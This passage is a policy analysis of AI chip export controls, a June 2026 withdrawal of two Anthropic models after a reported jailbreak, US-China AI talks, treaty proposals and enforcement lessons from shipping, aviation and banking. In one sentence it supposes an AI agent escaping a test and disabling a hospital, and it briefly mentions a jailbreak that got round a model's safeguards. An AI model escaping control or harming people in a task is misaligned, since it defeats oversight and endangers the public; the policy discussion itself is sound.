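Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a rule restricting this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 Nvidia H100 chips exceed this limit.

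The limit is so strict that a cluster at the limit would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold and more than ten years to reach California's. Data centres that share work count as one, so a developer can't avoid the rule by splitting a training run between small sites.

The rule also applies to chips that a data centre installed before it took on Chinese customers. Centres that were already serving them have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre won't disclose this, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. This costs BIS much less than sending inspectors, but sellers can still miss a shell company on a customer list that looks honest.

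Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the user is an American company whose supplier reports the shipments. The new rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have never been exported. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent these chips in Malaysia might therefore be able to rent them in Texas.

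### The defence bill

Congress is close to tightening chip controls further. In the first week of December, congressional leaders agreed to put three chip bills into the final version of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill's text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to pass it.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.
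- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some means of tracking their location or inventory.
- The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines, and then impose controls on foreign suppliers directly.

The Match Act responds to gaps in export controls. A House investigation found that American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers legally sold Chinese companies $38 billion of equipment in 2024, partly because the three countries' rules differed, according to Quartz's *China gets around U.S. chip export rules, lawmakers warn*. Foreign competitors could sometimes supply Chinese factories that American firms could not.

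As introduced in the House, the Overwatch bill also gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, agreed with the complaint that the bill would limit the president's freedom to act, while its sponsor compared it to the existing limits on arms sales (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)).

### Two models withdrawn in June

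In June 2026 the US government used export controls against Anthropic, an American developer. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly warned Bessent about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Amodei refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify withdrawing them (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

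The administration then imposed the controls. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic said it had no way to block foreign users and its own foreign employees in real time, so it withdrew both models from public use worldwide.

White House officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around Anthropic's safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible to give. On June 26 Commerce let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30, after Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak, it lifted the controls completely. Commerce reserved the right to reconsider if the company failed to keep its commitments.

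Legion LegalTech, a legal software firm with developers in Canada, sued the government over what it called "existential" harm. Four House members from both parties asked what the legal basis was. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, who was about to join OpenAI, complained that the approval requirements were secret and constantly changing.

The case shows how fast export controls can work. Commerce took two models off the market within days, which no American safety law could have done. The 2018 law behind export controls exempts Commerce from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and take public comments. It also rules out most ordinary court review, so a company like Legion has to argue that Commerce broke the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

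Such freedom weakens the tool as a way to enforce a rule. The earlier condition for deterrence, q × F > G, assumed that a firm that obeys pays no penalty. If the authority also penalises obedient firms with probability r, the condition becomes

(q − r) × F > G.

Suppose a firm gains $3 billion from a breach, the penalty costs it $10 billion, and the authority penalises half of all breaches. The expected penalty is $5 billion, which is enough to deter the firm. But if the authority also penalises 30% of the firms that did nothing wrong, obeying reduces the expected penalty by only $2 billion, so the breach is profitable. A firm that can't predict what will get its model withdrawn has more reason to please officials than to improve its safeguards.

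The jailbreak may have been serious enough to justify a pause, but outsiders can't judge whether it was. The objection to the June controls is that nobody had published a standard Anthropic could have met beforehand. The controls also restricted only Anthropic, so its rivals kept selling and the race continued without it for two weeks.

### Supply as a sanction

Some governments may want to use access to chips to enforce a safety agreement. A developer that broke the agreement would lose access to new chips and rented computing power until inspectors confirmed that the violation had stopped. This sanction would not require a foreign court to collect a fine, and it would work against a company that gives its models away. Because the government could restore access, the developer would have a reason to return to the agreement.

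Cutting off chips works slowly, because an offending firm keeps the chips it already has. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, then after three months a firm that receives no new chips still has 71% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after six months it has half. A cloud provider, by contrast, can end a rental the same day, so developers that rent much of their computing power are easier to punish than those that own it.

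Export law also doesn't limit how many chips American firms can use at home, such as in an OpenAI data centre in Texas. A safety agreement that relied on it would therefore punish Chinese firms and spare American ones. China would be unlikely to sign unless American law imposed an equal penalty on American firms, or China kept a comparable threat of its own. It may have one in rare earths, metals that electronics makers need and that are mostly refined in China.

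Current American policy is far from this. The January rule's stated purpose is to maintain American "technological superiority", and its conditions protect American supply and prevent diversion. None of them requires a Chinese buyer to test its models. Zhipu was one of the three Chinese firms that signed the Seoul safety commitments. Eight months later, Commerce added it to the Entity List, saying it was helping to modernise China's military. If a firm is refused chips however it behaves, r equals q in the formula, and the controls give the firm no reason to be careful.

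The defence bill would make this harder to change. If the law bans Blackwell sales for 18 months, the president can't offer them to a Chinese developer in return for inspections.

### Do the controls make the race worse?

Critics fear that the controls convince Chinese leaders that America wants to hold China back, which makes a promise of joint restraint less believable. They also expect customers who are cut off to build their own chips. The two effects would reinforce each other, because a sanction hurts a firm only to the extent that American chips are better than the best it can get elsewhere, so the threat of sanctions weakens as Chinese chips improve.

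The evidence on whether Chinese chips can replace American ones is mixed. Trump reportedly allowed H200 sales partly because Huawei's chips had improved. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replied that Huawei had obtained the improved chip illegally through shell companies, and that its next one, made only in Chinese factories, would be worse (The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). Demand for rented American chips in Southeast Asia also suggests that Chinese substitutes were not good enough. Both sides have an interest in the answer, and Moolenaar's claim about Huawei's next chip was a forecast.

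Moolenaar had earlier proposed letting China buy chips slightly better than those it can mass-produce (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*). This might keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, but they would lose little if the supply stopped.

Supporters of export controls can argue that a longer lead gives American firms room to slow down. In Gan's two-country model, a pause by the leader is useful for as long as the leader stays ahead. But the controls don't require anyone to use the lead for safety.

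The controls have not stopped the US and Chinese governments from talking. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule on renting took effect. A year earlier, after trade talks with China, BIS had suspended a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms (Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025)). Washington is evidently willing to trade controls for concessions, but if it trades them for concessions on tariffs or farm purchases, it can't also keep them to bargain for safety measures.

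The share of Chinese frontier training that runs on Chinese chips would be better evidence on substitutes. If the controls are causing the substitution, that share should rise faster after each tightening than before. A steady rise would prove little, because China has subsidised its chip industry since well before the AI controls began. It would also help to know why the approved H200s did not ship. The threat of denial is already weaker than it looks if Chinese buyers refused them to support domestic suppliers, but it may still be strong if American conditions held them up.

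Nobody has tested whether a Chinese developer would accept safety conditions in return for chips. The US Commerce Department could test this on a small scale without a new treaty, provided the defence bill does not restrict H200 licences. It could offer a licence to MiniMax, another Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments, on condition that the firm publishes the safety framework it promised there and lets an outside evaluator check it. A refusal would be hard to interpret, since the Chinese government might have ordered it. If MiniMax accepted and the evaluator found real changes, that would be the first direct evidence that access to chips can lead a developer to show restraint.

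## Agreements between governments

A chip licence with safety conditions could restrain one Chinese developer at a time. The Chinese government could order all Chinese developers to slow down, but it has little reason to do so while American firms do not. A single limit on both countries' firms would require each government to promise the other that it will restrain its own firms.

### From a treaty to a firm

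Treaties bind states, so a treaty that capped training runs would normally place no duty on OpenAI or DeepSeek. It would reach them in four steps:

1. Governments agree on a text, and each ratifies it, which means formally accepting its obligations.
2. Each government passes a domestic law that applies the cap to firms.
3. Each gives a regulator the staff and powers to supervise the firms on its territory.
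4. Other governments, or an international body, check that the regulator does its job.

In the United States, ratifying a treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but a successor can leave it just as easily. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way. Donald Trump withdrew from it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again.

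A ratified treaty can still fail if nobody turns it into domestic law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken a treaty by not telling Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that state courts did not have to follow that ruling unless Congress passed a law requiring it, and Texas then executed one of the prisoners.

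Supervision is probably the weakest step, because a government may want its own firm to win. It can break the agreement without saying so, by giving the regulator too few inspectors, accepting a firm's own figures or calling a training run military. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in Europe for years with software that cheated emissions tests. American researchers and regulators exposed the cheating in 2015, not the German authority that had approved the cars. The next year the European Commission began proceedings against Germany and three other countries for failing to penalise the company. An AI treaty would probably have no institution with the Commission's power over governments.

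Suppose a national regulator finds half of all breaches but reports only 40% of those to other governments, while foreign inspectors independently find 15% of all breaches. Other governments then learn of 32% of breaches, just below the one in three needed in the repeated game with a fine. If the regulator reported everything it found, they would learn of 57.5%. If it still reported only 40%, the foreign inspectors would have to more than triple their detection rate to reach the same figure.

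Inspectors who catch a government breaking an agreement usually can't fine it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, can report a violator to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto action there. An effective penalty has to come from other governments, which can stop observing the agreement themselves or cut off trade with the violator.

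### What governments have already agreed

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan signed it, but China did not. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including three Council members, ratify it, and none had done so by the end of 2025. Until the convention takes effect, signatories only have to avoid defeating its purpose.

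Once in force, the convention would require its members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. For private firms, each government may either apply the same duties or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, or research on systems not yet in use unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Members report to a conference that cannot punish them. Even if every country ratified it, the convention would hardly affect a race, because it does not limit training or its speed.

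In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts write an annual report that does not prescribe policy. The Dialogue plans to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can impose duties on governments or firms. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

AI summits have produced declarations with no legal force. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Seoul summit six months later brought the company commitments discussed earlier. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

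The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in November 2024, has done more practical work. Its members, including the American, British, Japanese and EU bodies, run joint tests and compare methods. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". China is not a member. Membership gives an institute no right to test models from another member's country, so the American government broke no Network rule when it asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's institute.

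### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would take place in November.

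The incident channel between the US and China could help if, for example, an American AI agent escaped from a test and disabled a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese officials might suspect a deliberate attack, and a prompt call from Washington could persuade them otherwise. But Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other.

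Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to pass on. Even then, the American government could pass on only the incidents that American firms had noticed.

On November 10 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

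Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In remarks quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI should remain under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. In 2024 Biden and Xi made a narrower promise, which the White House put in writing, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

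Officials had also planned a separate round of the dialogue for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Public accounts do not make clear whether it took place, and neither government appears to have published any result from it, such as a definition of an incident or a shared testing method. If the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen counts as the November exchange, it produced a spoken understanding about weapons but nothing about the pace of development.

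The dialogue is part of the trade talks, which Bessent leads with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. The two officials have the authority to exchange concessions, but a dispute over chips or tariffs could interrupt their work on safety. On December 1 China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using its rules on chips and rented computing power to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The trade truce comes up for renewal on January 10.

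Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations will allow. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Three proposals would go much further than this dialogue, and each would penalise countries that don't take part.

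### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than firms. It would set minimum standards for how countries license and supervise their developers, then examine each country's laws and its regulator's work. Certified countries would refuse to import uncertified countries' goods if AI was used to make them. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so a country that broke either one would risk losing its own certificate.

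The design uses trade to make it less worthwhile for a government to protect its national AI champion. Suppose the government values the champion's lead at $20 billion, and losing certification would cost the country's other exporters $5 billion a month. The government does better by enforcing the rules if it expects that failing to do so would lose the country its certification for more than four months. Other exporters, such as car makers and farmers, then have a reason to lobby for strict supervision of the AI firm.

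But customs officers can't see whether a factory used an uncertified model to design a shirt. If the ban covers every such product, it would block most trade and hurt the countries imposing it too. Few governments would stop buying from China or the United States over a lax AI regulator, and both countries know this. An excluded country could also challenge the ban at the World Trade Organization, though the countries imposing it could defend it on safety or national security grounds. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could move its most dangerous work into a military programme.

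The threat is more believable against a medium-sized country that wants to attract developers with weak rules. The threat could therefore stop firms from relocating to avoid regulation, even if it never restrained the two leading countries.

### An agency with control over chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using chips as the main incentive. Each country would first require its developers to notify the government before a frontier training run. Later it would ask for risk assessments and data centre audits, and developers could eventually need regulators' approval for both the run and the release. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. It could grow out of the network of safety institutes, starting with joint tests and ending with trial inspections of data centres.

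A Secure Chips Agreement would back up the agency. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. Members would register each chip under a unique number, track who held it and audit a random selection. The agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield argues that chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

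The import ban, like American export controls, would become less effective as Chinese chips improved, and it would barely affect the United States. The Netherlands and Taiwan supply essential machines and manufacturing and could in theory cut off American firms, but both rely on American protection. Belfield concedes that the plan makes less sense if developers learn to do more with less computing power or to spread training over many sites, and expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

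### A halt to superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and require runs from 10²² to be declared and monitored. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times as much computation as the ban would allow. People could still use existing models.

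Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to monitored sites. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the banned level and 18 days to reach the monitored one. An unregistered cluster of that size would therefore be of little use for secretly training a frontier model. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, because better training methods would let developers build more capable models while staying below the limit.

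The coalition could impose trade sanctions on a country that refuses to stop, then turn to sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. Critics can reasonably object that threatening a nuclear power's data centres might cause the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent. The research ban would require governments to monitor scientists and would face free speech objections in the United States. The halt would also delay medical and scientific benefits for an unknown time.

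MIRI argues that all these drawbacks are small compared with extinction. That may convince someone who puts the risk of continuing at 75%, like the racing firms in Gan's baseline, but someone who puts it at 1% will probably prefer a lighter rule. MIRI admits that the political will for the agreement does not exist, but thinks the draft is worth having ready in case that changes.

| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | MIRI |
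|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Any country that meets the standards | Allies first, then countries that want chips | Led by the United States and China, open to others |
| **Threshold** | Standards the organisation sets | About 10²⁶ operations, rising over time | Ban above 10²⁴, monitoring from 10²² |
| **Inspection** | Of national laws and regulators | Of national regulators, later of data centres | Of chips, their use and research |
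| **Penalty** | Loss of trade | Loss of chip imports | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| **Effect of leaving** | Loss of certificate and trade | No new advanced chips, but existing ones remain | 12 months' notice and proof that the country can't build dangerous AI |

The exit rule matters because a country could use a treaty to slow its rivals, then leave when it was ready to race. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows withdrawal on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would require a departing country to accept checks for its last year as a member, but a government that has decided to race may expel the inspectors. The other members would then need to respond before that country gained a decisive lead.

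### Waiting until enough countries join

A country that fears restraining itself alone can ratify a treaty that takes effect only after enough others have ratified it too. This works like the conditional pledge between two firms, but the threshold is harder to choose when more countries are involved.

Suppose five countries are considering a cap. Each country that obeys it loses 3 but makes the world safer, which is worth 1 to each of the five. A country that obeys alone has a net loss of 2, but if all five obey, each has a net gain of 2.

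If the treaty takes effect only if all five countries ratify it, ratifying is safe, because no country is bound until all of them are. A country that refuses gets 0, so each prefers to join. If the treaty needs only four countries, its four members get 1 each, while the country that stays out gets 4 without having to obey it. Every country would then prefer to be the one that stays out. Requiring all five removes that temptation but lets any government block the treaty, including one that thinks the danger is imaginary.

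A treaty can stall if it cannot take effect until particular countries ratify it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and needs ratification by 44 named countries. It is still not in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 countries that together produced 55% of developed countries' emissions. After the United States refused, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it in 2004 after the EU had agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

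An AI treaty could take effect once countries with a set share of the world's computing power have ratified it. Counting countries instead would be a mistake, since a hundred could ratify without covering a single frontier firm. If the United States had 70% of computing power, China 15% and everyone else 15%, the threshold would have to exceed 85% to require both the United States and China, because the other countries and the United States could reach 85% without China. The drafters could also name the countries whose ratification is essential, as the NPT did with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and require some others to ratify as well.

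As with the firms' pledge, the threshold does nothing to stop cheating once the treaty is in force.

### The case against treaties

Many treaties take longer to negotiate and ratify than the 18-month takeoff in Gan's baseline. The Partial Test Ban Treaty was faster. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in less than two weeks in July 1963, and it took effect that October. But the three countries had been discussing test bans since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them the year before, so the example is less encouraging than those dates suggest. It suggests that governments should prepare texts and train inspectors before a crisis, so that they have something to sign when they want an agreement.

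A second objection is that countries will make promises nobody can check. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. If the United States and China promised not to use unreleased models for research, each could find the other's promise just as hard to verify.

Governments do best to limit a treaty to what they can verify. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, because the parties could not agree on the inspections needed to police a complete ban. For AI, this approach would favour limits on large training runs over promises about safety spending or internal use, which are harder to verify. The drawback could be serious, since nuclear testing continued underground for decades, and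 AI firms might similarly shift their effort into whatever the treaty left out.

The last objection is about power. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Countries without frontier firms worry instead that a treaty would make the leaders' advantage permanent. India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. And any government that wanted to control its rivals would want control of a body that decided who could have advanced chips.

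Supporters answer, correctly, that an unrestrained race could put even more power in the hands of whoever wins it, but this does not justify every design. Trager and colleagues' organisation could only withdraw a certificate, while MIRI's coalition would control most of the world's AI chips and could authorise attacks. Belfield's paper also proposes that the United States and its allies eventually train frontier models in a joint project, which would let the same group build the technology and influence who else may build it. An inspection agency that could not own chips or train models would be easier to trust. It would probably also have to offer countries such as India and Brazil something to win them over, and the agency Belfield proposes would have a duty to share access to AI and its benefits as well as to inspect.

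## How other industries enforced rules across borders

Governments have faced a similar problem with refrigerants, shipping, airlines, banking and exports. In each industry, firms could gain by ignoring a rule while their competitors followed it, and some were based in countries that had little interest in stopping them. Five international regimes partly solved this problem. Trager and colleagues based their plan for certifying countries partly on three of them, those for shipping, aviation and money laundering.

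### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, but they damaged the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, noted in 1997 that such chemicals do the same damage wherever they are released. A country could therefore keep using CFCs and still benefit from other countries' restraint.

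The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits on producing and consuming CFCs, tightened them over time, and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Members report their data every year and review the limits at least every four years, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*. Rich members also help poorer ones pay for substitutes.

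The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade ban made joining this treaty more attractive as more countries joined. By contrast, he thinks the Paris climate agreement gives countries too little assurance that others will do their part (Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*).

In the previous section's example, each of five countries loses 3 by obeying a cap, and its obedience is worth 1 to all five. Suppose members also stop trading with non-members, and each side loses 2 for every broken trade link. If three others have joined, a country gets −1 by joining and −3 by staying out, so it joins. If only two have joined, it gets −4 by joining and −2 by staying out, so it stays out. The trade ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a tipping point at three members. The first three still need some assurance that others will follow.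 The Montreal Protocol provided it by taking effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified.

Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and world consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls has fallen by about 98%. In 2009 a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. The simulation shows how dangerous the chemicals were, but not how much of the reduction the treaty caused. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries might have made the cuts of the late 1980s without it. American officials expected the United States to benefit even if it acted alone, and the largest producers had substitutes to sell.

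The worst known breach began around 2012. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman note that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose again in China. Scientists did not report the rise until 2018, after measuring the gas in the atmosphere. It had not appeared in governments' own reports. Emissions fell quickly once researchers had traced much of the increase to eastern China and the Chinese government had acted.

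### Ports and badly kept ships

A shipowner can choose which country's flag to fly. Some countries earn fees by registering foreign ships and then inspect them loosely, so an owner can save on repairs by choosing one of those flags. Since 1982, European port authorities have worked together under the Paris Memorandum to inspect foreign ships and detain dangerous ones until the owner repairs them. Other regions have copied the system. Inspectors apply the same standards to ships from countries that never ratified the safety rules, so an owner can't avoid the rules by choosing one of those flags.

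Inspectors around the world made more than 77,400 visits to about 32,470 ships in 2025, according to RightShip's *The Inspection Iceberg*. They detained a ship after 3.6% of those visits, and each detained ship lost an average of 5.6 days. If a lost day costs $15,000, the average ship's expected loss is only about $7,200 a year, much less than a large repair costs. But a ship with a serious fault is far more likely than average to be detained, and its owner then has to pay for the repair anyway, so detention takes away what the owner gained by breaking the rules and adds a penalty.

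Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 suggest that inspections improve ships. In 874 repeat inspections, the expected number of faults was 63% lower than at the previous inspection. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, since a ship inspected at its worst will often look better next time. Fewer faults also don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Researchers who compared 183,000 inspections with 11,000 accidents could measure an effect on very serious accidents but not on less serious ones.

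The Paris group also ranks flags on white, grey and black lists, and it now inspects risky ships more often than safe ones. SWZ Maritime reports that the group's inspections fell from about 24,000 in 2008 to 18,000 in 2017, while detentions fell from about 1,200 to 700. The detention rate fell from 5% to 3.9%, even though inspectors were concentrating on riskier ships. The decline is encouraging, but owners also bought many new ships in those years, which probably explains some of it.

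The main failure is that inspectors miss dangerous ships. More than 70% of the vessels in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected that year, according to a study reported by TradeWinds, though the pandemic disrupted inspections. The study suggested that better risk models could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss. Enforcement also varies by port. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (2017) found significant differences between member states in how often inspectors found a fault or detained a ship.

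A finding in *On ship Detentions* (2023) applies directly to races. When shipping markets boom, owners may keep evading the rules and hope that inspectors miss the faults, because a ship at sea earns so much. Being detained also costs more per day in a boom, but apparently not always enough to deter them. Detentions recently rose by about 70% over five years while inspections stayed flat, according to The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet*. The figure comes from a company that sells safety equipment, and the rise could be due to either worse ships or stricter inspectors.

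### Airlines and the authorities that supervise them

An airline saves money if its national authority is lax about maintenance and pilot training. Foreign governments can't easily inspect every aircraft or cockpit, so they audit the authority instead. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has done this since 1999. It cannot ground airlines, but the United States and the EU can keep them out of their own airspace.

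The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether a country's aviation authority meets the UN agency's standards. If it doesn't, the country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add any. Mexico lost its full rating in May 2021. For 28 months its airlines could not add routes to the United States, while American airlines could still expand in Mexico. Mexico changed its aviation law in 2023 and regained the rating that September. The sanction gave Mexican airlines a reason to want a better regulator, though one case can't show how often this works.

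Crashes are so rare that it is hard to measure whether the audits prevent them. A country whose airlines make 100,000 flights a year, with one fatal accident per two million flights, would have one about every 20 years. Even if bad supervision doubled the risk, the increase could take decades to notice in that country's accident record. Comparing many countries helps, but those with weak authorities often also have older aircraft and worse airports.

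The international aviation safety system's most serious recent failure occurred under its most respected regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus, and a congressional investigation found in 2020 that this pressure had led the company to cut costs and protect its schedule. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the safety approval, and foreign regulators largely accepted the FAA's decision. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later.

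### The money laundering lists

A country with lax banking rules can attract customers who want to hide money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and reviews how well countries meet them. It puts countries that have serious weaknesses but promise to fix them on a "grey list", and it can put those that don't cooperate on a blacklist. Grey-listing doesn't itself restrict transactions, but foreign banks check payments more closely or drop customers in the country because they fear penalties from their own regulators.

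In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing lowered capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. They compared quarterly capital flows in mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, and used machine learning to choose control variables from 2,842 candidates.

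That is a large effect, but the estimate depends on the length of the period counted around the announcement. A shorter period gives 4.8% and a longer one 8.2%. Grey-listings account for only 0.7% of the observations, and several earlier studies found little or no effect.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a smaller drop in inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. This may be partly because they tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from investors' earlier reaction to the review. When a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss. A country that expects a partial recovery has less reason to reform once it is listed, though more reason to avoid being listed.

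Neither study measures money laundering. *Global Shell Games* (2014), by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J.C. Sharman, reports a more direct test. They posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies, asking for a company whose owner authorities could not trace. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for the proof of identity that FATF's standards require. Firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure for years, followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

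The main failure of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) regime is that it mostly pressures countries that can't resist. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest rating on the transparency of company ownership but did not grey-list it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but by late 2025 it had not put Russia on its grey list or its black list, despite Ukraine's requests.

### Bribery and prosecution at home

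A company that refuses to bribe foreign officials can lose contracts to one that pays. The United States banned such bribes in 1977, and American companies complained that foreign rivals could still pay bribes. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 requires each member to make foreign bribery a crime and pursue its own companies for it. Other members review its record and publish what they find. The original members accounted for 64% of world exports and 85% of foreign direct investment.

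Companies rarely admit to bribery in surveys, so Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, used a list experiment with foreign firms in Vietnam. Half the firms saw three harmless ways to speed up registration and said how many they had used, without saying which. The other half saw the same list with a bribe added. The second group's average was 0.25 higher (1.88 versus 1.63), so about 25% of firms had paid a bribe.

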